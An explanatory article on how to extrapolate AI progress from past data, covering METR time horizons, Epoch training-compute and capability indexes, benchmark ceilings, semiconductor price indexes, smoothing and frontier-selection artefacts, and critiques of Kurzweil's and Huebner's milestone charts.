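# Forecasting AI progress from past trends: how much data to use when a curve flattens, falls or steepens

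## What extrapolating a curve involves, and where the choice of data enters

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it into the future. Demographers and economists have long used it, and many claims about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve now rely on it. A forecaster plots a measurement of each AI model in a series against the model's release date, finds the line that runs closest to the points and reads off a value for a later date. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing which data to include is harder and can change the forecast a great deal.

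METR (2026), a research non-profit, estimates how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. In its January 2026 figures, that length doubles about every seven months if the fit starts in 2019, and about every three months if it starts in 2024. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. A task of one working month (167 hours) is almost exactly five doublings longer. Models would reach that length in the summer of 2028 at the pace since 2019, or in February 2027 at the pace since 2024. Both calculations are correct, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one start date over the other.

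### Logarithmic plots, growth rates and doubling times

Steady percentage growth is hard to show on an ordinary axis. METR's estimate for the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is 3.5 minutes. On a chart tall enough for 320 minutes, GPT-4 sits about 1% of the way up, and its predecessors look like zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 4 to 8 minutes takes up as much room as the step from 4 to 8 hours. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line, which bends if the rate changes.

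A logarithmic plot can make wide uncertainty look modest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a thirteenfold range, but it takes up the height of less than four doublings on the chart. Flattening is also easy to misread on such a plot. A quantity that goes 100, 200, 300, 400 adds the same amount every year, but its curve flattens because its percentage growth is falling.

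The straight line has the equation

log y = a + bt

where y is the measured quantity, t is the time in years since some starting date, and log is the natural logarithm (ln). The constant a is the logarithm of the fitted value at the starting date, and b is the growth rate. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. Since those distances are logarithms, a model at half the trend value counts as just as far off as a model at twice the trend value.

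Each year multiplies y by e^b. The doubling time T is the time after which y has grown by a factor of two, so e^(bT) = 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / b ≈ 0.693 / b

Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, b = ln 5 ≈ 1.609, and the doubling time is T ≈ 0.693 / 1.609 ≈ 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The value of b differs from the percentage growth rate. For example, a quantity that grows 49% a year has b = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40 and doubles in about 1.7 years.

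If every measurement is too high by the same factor, the error raises a in this equation but doesn't change b, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about levels and still right about the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human task times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people moved the models' estimated time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows over time would affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler notes that this could be the case if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which can't be determined from METR's public data.

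Doubling times usually come with a confidence interval, which reflects the scatter of the chosen points around the chosen line but not the uncertainty about whether other points or another line would have been better. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the method above to 47 frontier models from 2010 to 2024 and estimates that training computation doubled every 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5. Epoch AI gives growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, or a doubling time of 5.6 months, which is outside that interval. The two fits probably count different models.

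### Four quantities and their units

Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP/s per US dollar, adjusted for inflation. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and GPUs are the graphics chips on which most AI runs. Epoch AI instead measures price-performance in bit-operations per second per dollar, and finds that it has grown about 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). In its example, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 and does roughly 200 times as much computing, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much.

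Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. Even a small vision network from the University of Montreal in 2010 took about 3.5 × 10^14 operations, by Epoch AI's count. Developers do not always publish the figure, so some points on a training-compute chart are estimates. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI makes these estimates from the size of the model and its training data, the hardware and training time, the cost, or the model's test scores.

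The time horizon is METR's measure, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. They timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a financial program to run fast on a GPU takes 8 hours. For each model METR then fits a curve to the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes:

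log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the model's ability and β is how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β.

Time horizons are measured in minutes of skilled human work. The model's own running time is usually several times shorter. The same proportional increase in horizon can be a larger gain at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also note that release dates are not used to estimate a horizon. The exponential growth on METR's chart is therefore a finding, not an assumption of the method.

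The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, into one score. Single benchmarks wear out within months or a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by giving each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α of its own, and fitting them all at once to

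score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the overlapping results make it possible to place old and new benchmarks on the same scale.

The zero and the size of a point on the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The number of points needed to raise a test score by a given amount varies by test. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. ECI therefore already behaves like a logarithm, so a forecaster fits a straight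 line to the score itself. Its growth rate is in points per year, because a "doubling" of ECI would mean nothing.

Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which METR used in a November 2026 report on the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report as finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

### The choices in the order a forecaster meets them

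Two people can begin with the same question and part ways at any of six points.

1. The measure. Every test has a ceiling, the highest value it can register, above which better systems look alike. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.
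2. Smoothing and selection of points. Smoothing replaces raw points by averages or fitted values. Selection decides which systems count at all: a frontier series, for instance, keeps only those that beat every earlier one. Epoch AI's price-performance figures average over what buyers purchased in each quarter, and so lie below the best chip on sale.
3. The data window, meaning the span of dates whose data go into the fit.
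4. The test for a trend break, a date at which the slope or level of the trend changes lastingly. A steep last year may be a break, or it may be two good models in a row.
5. The shape of the future curve. A straight line on a logarithmic plot continues exponential growth. An S-curve starts out about the same and then levels off, while superexponential growth has a doubling time that itself gets shorter. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) sets an S-curve with a coming plateau against METR's straight line. METR's objection is that data from the early part of an S-curve barely constrain where it levels off, so small changes in the points give wildly different plateaus.
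6. The backtest, in which the forecaster fits the same method to data up to some past date and scores it on what came next.

The order of the steps matters because a mistake in one step carries into later ones. If nobody notices that a benchmark has hit its ceiling, its flat scores will look like a trend break at the fourth step and a reason to draw an S-curve at the fifth.

### Two opposed rules

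Forecasters tend to use one of two rules to decide how much data to include. One is to use all of it, which guards against noise and cherry-picking. When there are few points, one model that scores well by luck near the end can change the slope of the whole line, and a longer series reduces its influence. Forecasters who always use all the data also can't try several start years and keep the one that gives the answer they like most. METR's data offer some support for this rule. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell by almost a fifth, while its estimate since 2019 hardly changed. This comparison makes the longer series look slightly more stable than it is, though, because both versions use the same measurements for the three earliest models.

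Using recent data guards against assuming that an old regime still holds. Trends have causes, such as budgets, chip designs and training methods. Once those change, the older points describe a process that has stopped operating, and adding more of them makes the estimate steadier but still wrong. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon was doubling around every 135 days that year, compared with around every 210 days historically. A forecast based on the 210-day figure assumes that whatever made 2025 faster would not last.

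Training compute has embarrassed both rules at different times. Kwa and colleagues recount that its growth sped up around 2010, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took hold. A forecaster in 2012 who fitted all the earlier decades would have expected far too little. They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year. Anyone who took that recent stretch as the new normal would have expected far too much: the rate since 2020 is fivefold, and over five years the difference compounds to a factor of about 65. (The two series do not count exactly the same models, so the true gap may be smaller.)

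Both rules still require judgement. "All the data" starts wherever somebody began the series, which is 2019 for the time horizon and 2010 for Epoch AI's 4.4-fold figure. "Recent" data needs a cut-off, and a forecaster who sets it after seeing the plot has already let the last few points influence the forecast.

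## Checking whether a flat stretch lies in the technology or in the measurement

Neither rule is much use if the recent points are wrong. A series can flatten because the technology has stopped improving or because the measure has stopped detecting improvement, and the two look identical on a chart. This check therefore comes before choosing how many years of data to use.

### Microprocessor prices from 2000 to 2013

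Economists have argued over this problem with the prices of microprocessors, the central chips of personal computers. In the official US measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index, microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009 and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Anyone who extended the 2009–2013 trend would have concluded that chips had almost stopped getting cheaper.

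In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found this odd because the chips kept improving. Intel, the dominant maker, was still shrinking its circuits every two years. Performance on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, rose about 29% a year from 2004 to 2013.

They traced much of the discrepancy to a change in how Intel set its list prices. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of the chip's release, but did so for only about 60% of the chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. This affects the official index because it uses a matched-model method, which compares each chip's price with the same chip's price a period earlier. Suppose a chip costs $300 both this year and next, and next year Intel introduces one that is 50% faster for the same price.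 The index records no change, although the price per unit of performance has fallen by a third.

Byrne and colleagues built a hedonic index instead, which uses a regression to separate the effect of quality on price from the effect of time. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

ln P = a + b ln S + dD

where P is a chip's list price, S is its SPEC score and D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The price change at constant quality is then e^d − 1, and chaining the pairs gives the index. They used only the prices from each chip's first four quarters. List prices of older chips might hide discounts, or belong to chips that few people still bought, and nobody outside Intel could tell which.

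| Yearly price change | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, quality measured by SPEC score | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, quality measured by technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |

For the last row, the same authors reran the regression with features such as clock speed, number of cores and memory in place of the SPEC score. Much of the slowdown reappeared. They distrust this version because it implies that chip quality did not improve at all from 2010 to 2013. Clock speeds had stalled around 2004 because chips ran too hot, but Intel had raised performance in other ways.

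Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, thinks the features belong in the regression. They affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so a regression on speed alone can mistake their effect on price for a change over time. In his simulated market, the price fell by $10, but the speed-only regression estimated a fall of $75. His own price index, which uses a dozen features and covers all of Intel's desktop chips, fell about 50% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, but only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He also cites Sawyer and So, who reproduced the rapid fall after 2009 using early list prices and SPEC scores, but found a much smaller fall after adding the features.

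Flamm also tested the idea of hidden discounts. He compared list prices with internet retail prices for 163 chips between 2000 and 2010 and found no detectable change in the relation between them after 2006. This is evidence against growing discounts, although retail prices may not reflect what large computer makers pay, and the data end just as the rival indexes move furthest apart. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* reports that the official price index for whole computers had slowed as well, which was a further difficulty for Byrne and his coauthors. They suspected a measurement problem there too but had not yet shown one.

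The annual falls behind the 42% average for 2009 to 2013 also varied widely. The published coefficients for the four pairs of years imply falls of 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%. The exceptional 64% fall raises the average considerably, and the final fall is the smallest since the series began in 2000.

Some of the slowdown was probably real, since SPEC performance had grown 60% a year in the 1990s, about twice the later rate of 29%. But the official price fall of 6% a year is hard to believe, because even if new chips cost as much as old ones, 29% more performance each year would mean that the price of a given level of performance fell 22% a year. A forecaster in 2013 had good reason to reject the official rate as a trend, but less reason to replace it with 42%.

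### Ceilings in AI benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks flatten near the top by construction. On the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes, a small gain in a model's capability raises its score in proportion to

α × score × (1 − score)

where α is the benchmark's slope. The product is 0.25α at a score of 50%, 0.09α at 90% and about 0.01α at 99%. A developer whose models improve at a perfectly constant pace will therefore see the score rise 25 times more slowly at 99% than at 50%.

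A benchmark's real ceiling is often below 100%. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If the ceiling is 93.5%, GPT-4 was 7.1 points short of it and GPT-4.1 was 3.3 points short, so more than half of the avoidable mistakes had gone even though the score had risen by less than four points.

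An index can keep tracking progress after models near the top score on one test by linking that test to a harder one. For example, two tests might have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 4, and four models might have capabilities of 0, 2, 4 and 6. The models score 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8% on the easy test, where progress appears to level off, and 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% on the hard test, where it appears to take off. The second model's 88% places it two units above the easy test, and its 12% places it two units below the hard one, so the tests must be four units apart. On this shared scale, the four models are evenly spaced.

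Something similar happened in practice. While MMLU scores were flat, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test with a similar range of subjects, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026, according to Lee. The method fails once the strongest models score near the maximum on every test in the index. Their scores then hardly differ, and a few lucky answers or faulty questions can determine how far apart the index puts them.

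### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of METR's tasks

The time horizon has no maximum, but METR can only estimate it well if the model fails a fair number of tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, which is about eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every three months, or about a year and a half if it doubles every seven.

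The upper end is so uncertain because METR's suite has too few long tasks to test it well. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success, which means its odds of success are 4 to 1 on 4-hour tasks. If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, its odds are even on 16-hour tasks. Under METR's formula, the odds therefore halve with each doubling of task length, so Mythos would succeed on about 33% of 32-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Results on tasks that long would narrow the estimate, but Lee notes that the hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. Even after METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

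With so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the estimates. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The scarcity of long tasks also makes the estimates more sensitive to statistical settings. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so it changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

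This alone doesn't flatten METR's chart. But if several later models all scored "at least 16 hours" and someone plotted each of them at 16, the chart would show a plateau at the limit of what the tasks can measure.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that the suite runs out of sufficiently hard tasks only at the 50% success level, and that requiring 80% or 95% leaves plenty of room to measure progress. He is right about 80%, where the suite has tasks both shorter and longer than 4 hours. A forecaster who needs a usable number for Mythos would do better with the 80% series. But at 95%, a few badly specified tasks could keep any model from reaching the threshold.

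In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to extend the time-horizon measurement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

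Longer tasks add uncertainty because it is hard to measure how long people take to complete them. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few skilled programmers can leave their jobs for a month to make one. Estimating the human time avoids that expense, but any error in the estimates causes an error in the horizons of the newest models.

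METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert buy the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure has no ceiling like a score of 100%, but it does have a floor. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their results did not show which was better.

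### How the vertical axis makes or removes a bend

Even when the measurement is sound, the choice of axis affects how the trend looks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Lee gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, three months later. On a linear axis, this increase is larger than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic axis, it is 1.2 doublings, a little ahead of the recent trend. The limits of the axis matter too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, which hid how far above the trend the model might be.

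The choice of axis can even change which of two results improved more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents succeed at its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points. The success rate grew by a larger factor on the longer tasks (2.7 against 2), but the failure rate fell by a larger percentage on the shorter ones (30% against 25%).

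Some critics go further and argue that benchmarks can only rank models. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, and the difference in hardness between 9 and 10 is far bigger than between 8 and 9. Similarly, a model that scores 60% is probably better than one that scores 40%, but we can't tell from the scores how much better. ECI does estimate distances between models, but it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Another family of curves could keep the models in much the same order but space them differently. On this view, linear growth in ECI is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, because ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of a time horizon.

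The objection is correct for claims about the rate of progress, but not for claims that progress has stopped. A forecaster needs only a ranking to say that no new model beats the old ones, because any rescaling that keeps the models in order also keeps a true standstill flat. Saying that progress has halved requires a scale with meaningful distances. A forecaster can often avoid the problem by predicting something with practical meaning, such as the date when agents will complete a given kind of task half the time.

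Perplexity seems to offer a more natural scale. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average of −ln p, and p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had published how the perplexity of its models had improved in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. OpenAI urged other developers to do the same and proposed the measure as a way to pace AI development.

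A flat perplexity curve would not show that capabilities had stalled. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks and can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text.

Perplexity also flattens as it nears a floor above 1, because nobody can predict every next word. If the floor were 5, a fall from 7 to 6 would remove half of the avoidable uncertainty but look like a 14% improvement.

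### Signs that a plateau is an artefact

The most useful sign that the flat stretch lies in the measurement is that other measures of the same thing keep rising. Chip performance kept rising while the official price index flattened, and OpenAI's success rates rose during months when METR's older tasks were too easy for the best models. The other measure has to be reasonably independent, though. ECI and the time horizon both rest largely on well-defined tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A forecaster also can't simply apply the level or slope of one series to another. Naam calculates that AI models reach 80% success on real work that takes a person only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with hours on METR's tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of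 METR's trend implies.

Another sign of a measurement problem is that the curve flattens near the highest attainable score, which is about 93% on MMLU, or near the longest tasks in METR's suite. If several developers' models level off at the same score in different years, the test is the likely cause. If they level off in the same year at different scores, the cause is more likely to be something that happened that year, such as a chip shortage or a change in data collection.

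Such a change is the third thing to look for, and the records usually give its date. Intel's list prices became rigid over the same years in which the official index slowed. The best remedy is to measure the same items with both the old and new instruments. When SPEC replaced its test programs in 2006, Byrne and colleagues used the old programs for every pair of years up to 2005–06 and the new ones from 2006–07 on. They never compared an old score with a new one, so the switch could not be mistaken for a change in the chips. Where no overlap exists, it is safer to fit the two stretches separately and to enter a reading like the one for Mythos as a lower bound.

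## Smoothing the data and selecting which points count

Forecasters rarely fit a line to all the raw measurements, even when the measurements are sound. They may average neighbouring points to reduce noise, or drop every system that fails to set a record. Either treatment can shift, hide or create a change in the trend, and the most recent years are affected most.

### What averaging does to a turn

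A trailing moving average replaces each value with the mean of itself and the k − 1 values before it:

S_t = (x_t + x_(t−1) + … + x_(t−k+1)) / k

The values in that window are on average (k − 1)/2 periods old, so on a straight-line trend the smoothed line lags the raw data by the same amount. A 12-month average lags by 5.5 months. If a quantity doubles every three months and the forecaster averages its logarithms over 12 months, the latest smoothed value is too low by a factor of about 3.6 (2^(5.5/3)). The slope is still right as long as growth stays steady.

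Smoothing distorts the trend when growth changes. In the table below, a quantity rises by 10 each period until period 6 and then stays flat. All the smoothers use five points.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Trailing average | – | – | – | – | 30 | 40 | 48 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
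| Centred average | – | – | 30 | 40 | 48 | 54 | 58 | 60 | – | – |
| Line through the latest five points, read at its newest end | – | – | – | – | 50 | 60 | 64 | 64 | 62 | 60 |

The trailing average keeps rising for four more periods, by 8, 6, 4 and 2. At period 8 it shows what looks like a gentle slowdown, although there has been no growth for two periods. Each step equals (x_t − x_(t−k)) / k, where x_t is the newest value and x_(t−k) is the one that has just left the window. The slope of a trailing average is therefore the mean growth over the last k periods, and an unusual old value can change the average just by leaving the window.

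A centred average uses the same number of values from each side of a point, so it has no lag, but it rounds off the corner. In the example, it starts to bend at period 5, before growth has stopped, and it has no value for the last two periods.

Averaging by decade, or over any other block, can hide the stop. Splitting the ten points into two blocks of five gives means of 30 and 60. A line through those two means rises by 6 per period and reaches 90 in the next block, even though the second block was flat.

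### The end-point problem

Local regression fits a separate short line around each date, usually giving the nearest points the most weight, and takes the line's height at that date as the smoothed value. In the middle of a series, points on both sides constrain the line, but at the latest date all the neighbouring points are earlier, so the end of the line is less constrained. The last row of the table shows the simplest version, with equal weights. It follows steady growth without lag but overshoots after growth stops, reaching 64 and then falling back to 60. A chart of these readings would show a peak and a decline that are not in the data.

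Extrapolation starts from the latest date, so this is the worst place for a smoother to be unreliable. Economists know the problem best from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard way of separating a trend from the business cycle. For data y_t, the filter picks the trend values g_t that minimise

Σ (y_t − g_t)² + λ Σ [(g_t − g_(t−1)) − (g_(t−1) − g_(t−2))]²

The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes of slope. When λ is close to zero, the trend nearly matches the data, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists almost always set λ to 1,600 for quarterly figures.

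Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, applied the filter to US stock prices. When he used the whole series, the trend was nearly flat throughout the 2000s and the crash of 2008 looked like a temporary dip. When he calculated each quarter's trend from only the data up to that quarter, the trend fell during recessions, because an observer in early 2009 could not know that prices were about to recover and would have judged much of the fall to be permanent. Smoothing a chart with later data therefore makes a method look better at recognising turns than it will be when the next one happens. A simple check for any smoother is to delete the last few points, smooth again and see how much the trend changes at the new last point.

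Hamilton also questioned the value of λ. Hodrick and Prescott had assumed that a large quarterly movement is about 5% in the cycle and an eighth of a percent in the trend, which gives λ = (5 ÷ 1/8)² = 1,600. When Hamilton estimated λ from common economic series, he got around 1 or lower. With λ = 1 the trend hardly differs from the raw data, so the smoothness of the usual charts comes from the assumed value of λ.

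He proposes predicting each value from the four quarterly values that were the latest available two years earlier. The prediction is the trend, and the error is the cycle. This method never uses later data, but it calculates the trend from figures at least two years old, so the trend also shows a turn late.

### Cycles that come from the averaging

In the 1920s the statisticians Eugen Slutsky and Udny Yule showed that averaging random numbers produces what look like cycles. Two neighbouring averages of k values share k − 1 of them, so the correlation between them is (k − 1)/k, or 0.9 for a ten-year average, even if the underlying numbers are unrelated. High averages therefore cluster together, as do low ones, and the chart shows long waves that seem to need an explanation. Hamilton found something similar with the Hodrick-Prescott filter. Quarterly changes in stock prices and consumer spending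 are hard to predict from their own past, but the "cycles" that the filter extracts from them are easy to predict from their own past and from each other.

This Slutsky-Yule effect also distorts confidence intervals. Fifty years of data yield 41 overlapping ten-year averages but only five that share no years. A regression on the smoothed points treats them as 41 independent observations and gives an interval that is far too narrow. It is safer to fit the raw points and keep the smoothed line for display.

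### Frontier series

Keeping only record-setting models suits questions about the best system available, since small, cheap models not built to set records don't pull the series down. But the resulting series is a running maximum, so it can only rise or stay flat. Suppose six successive models score 40, 55, 50, 52, 54 and 70. The running maximum is 40, 55, 55, 55, 55 and 70, which looks like a plateau followed by a leap. The full series drops after the second model, then rises steadily during the apparent plateau. If the 55 was a lucky result from a model that would normally score 48, averaging would dilute the error, but the running maximum keeps it until another model scores higher.

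Noise alone can also make a frontier look as if progress has slowed. If scores fluctuate at random with no trend, the nth score has a 1/n chance of being a record. The expected number of records in n scores is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which gives about 2.9 in the first ten scores and only 2.3 more in the next ninety. The frontier therefore climbs quickly and then flattens.

Gaps between records are also easy to overinterpret. If records arrive at random, every three months on average, about one gap in seven will last longer than six months. Among eight gaps, or roughly two years, the chance that at least one lasts that long is about 69%, so half a year without a new record is weak evidence of a slowdown.

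### Kurzweil's milestone charts

Selection matters even more when the data are lists of events that someone considered important. In 2005, two authors used such lists and reached opposite conclusions about the history of technology.

Kurzweil (2005) argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that technological change keeps accelerating. His evidence includes a chart of computing's price-performance and several charts of milestones. The milestone charts plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. These intervals range from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which he reads as one continuous acceleration through biology and technology.

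In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) had already asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve. He wrote that a pessimist could argue that space exploration was winding down by starting with Sputnik, moving on to Apollo and the space shuttle, and ending with the then-recent failures of Mars missions. Lanier thought that extrapolation was meaningless and that Kurzweil's was essentially similar. He also objected to putting the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms over 500 million years ago, on the same curve as modern inventions.

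In his book, Kurzweil answers that the line doesn't depend on his selection of events. He plots fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and gets a thicker band with the same slope. He then plots 28 "canonical milestones", which the physicist Theodore Modis made by grouping similar events from different lists. Kurzweil says the grouping removes the noise.

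Modis disagreed with this use of his work. He explains in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) that he had collected the lists himself and that they were not fifteen independent sources. One had reached him without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and twelve others had influenced both. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Averaging thirteen lists with independent errors would cut the noise by a factor of about 3.6 (the square root of 13), but it would not reduce an error they share. Counting the average as another list makes the agreement look closer without adding information.

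The lists probably share an error, because people remember and record recent events in more detail. An event from T years ago can't be followed by a gap longer than T, since the next event on the list has already happened. If each event is about half as old as the one before it, every gap is about half the age of its event and the points form a straight line. Kurzweil's two examples fit this pattern. Life is roughly 4 billion years old and the gap after it is 2 billion years. The personal computer was about 30 years old when he wrote, and the gap after it is 14 years. The *Britannica* list goes straight from the advent of modern humans, 100,000 years ago, to the present, so its last gap must equal that event's age. A historian in 1500 who also gave more space to recent events would have found an acceleration towards 1500. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats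 the milestones as a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, but that date may largely reflect when people wrote the lists.

The charts are poor evidence that technological change is still speeding up, though it is surely faster now than it was in the Stone Age. Only three of the 28 milestones come after 1873: modern physics, a cluster around DNA and the transistor, and the internet. In Modis's list from 2002, the last three gaps are 125, 50 and 45 years, so the latest is hardly shorter than the one before. Modis prefers an S-curve, which puts the next milestone 38 years after 1995. He calculates that the milestone would come after about 13 years if the acceleration lasted somewhat longer. He adds that the data are too uncertain for anyone to take such fits seriously.

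### Huebner's innovation curve

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval weapons centre, used a much longer list and found a decline. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book by Bunch and Hellemans, *The History of Science and Technology*. He divided the number of events per year by the world's population and plotted the result as ten-year averages, the highest of which falls around 1845. He then fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, to the yearly values from 1453 to 2003:

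r = k₁ P^(k₂) exp(−k₃ [P^(k₂) (t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions, t is the year, and the fit determines μ and the three constants k. The fitted curve peaks in 1873, almost three decades after the highest average, and by 2024 it drops below the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Huebner used the total number of events under the curve to estimate that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004.

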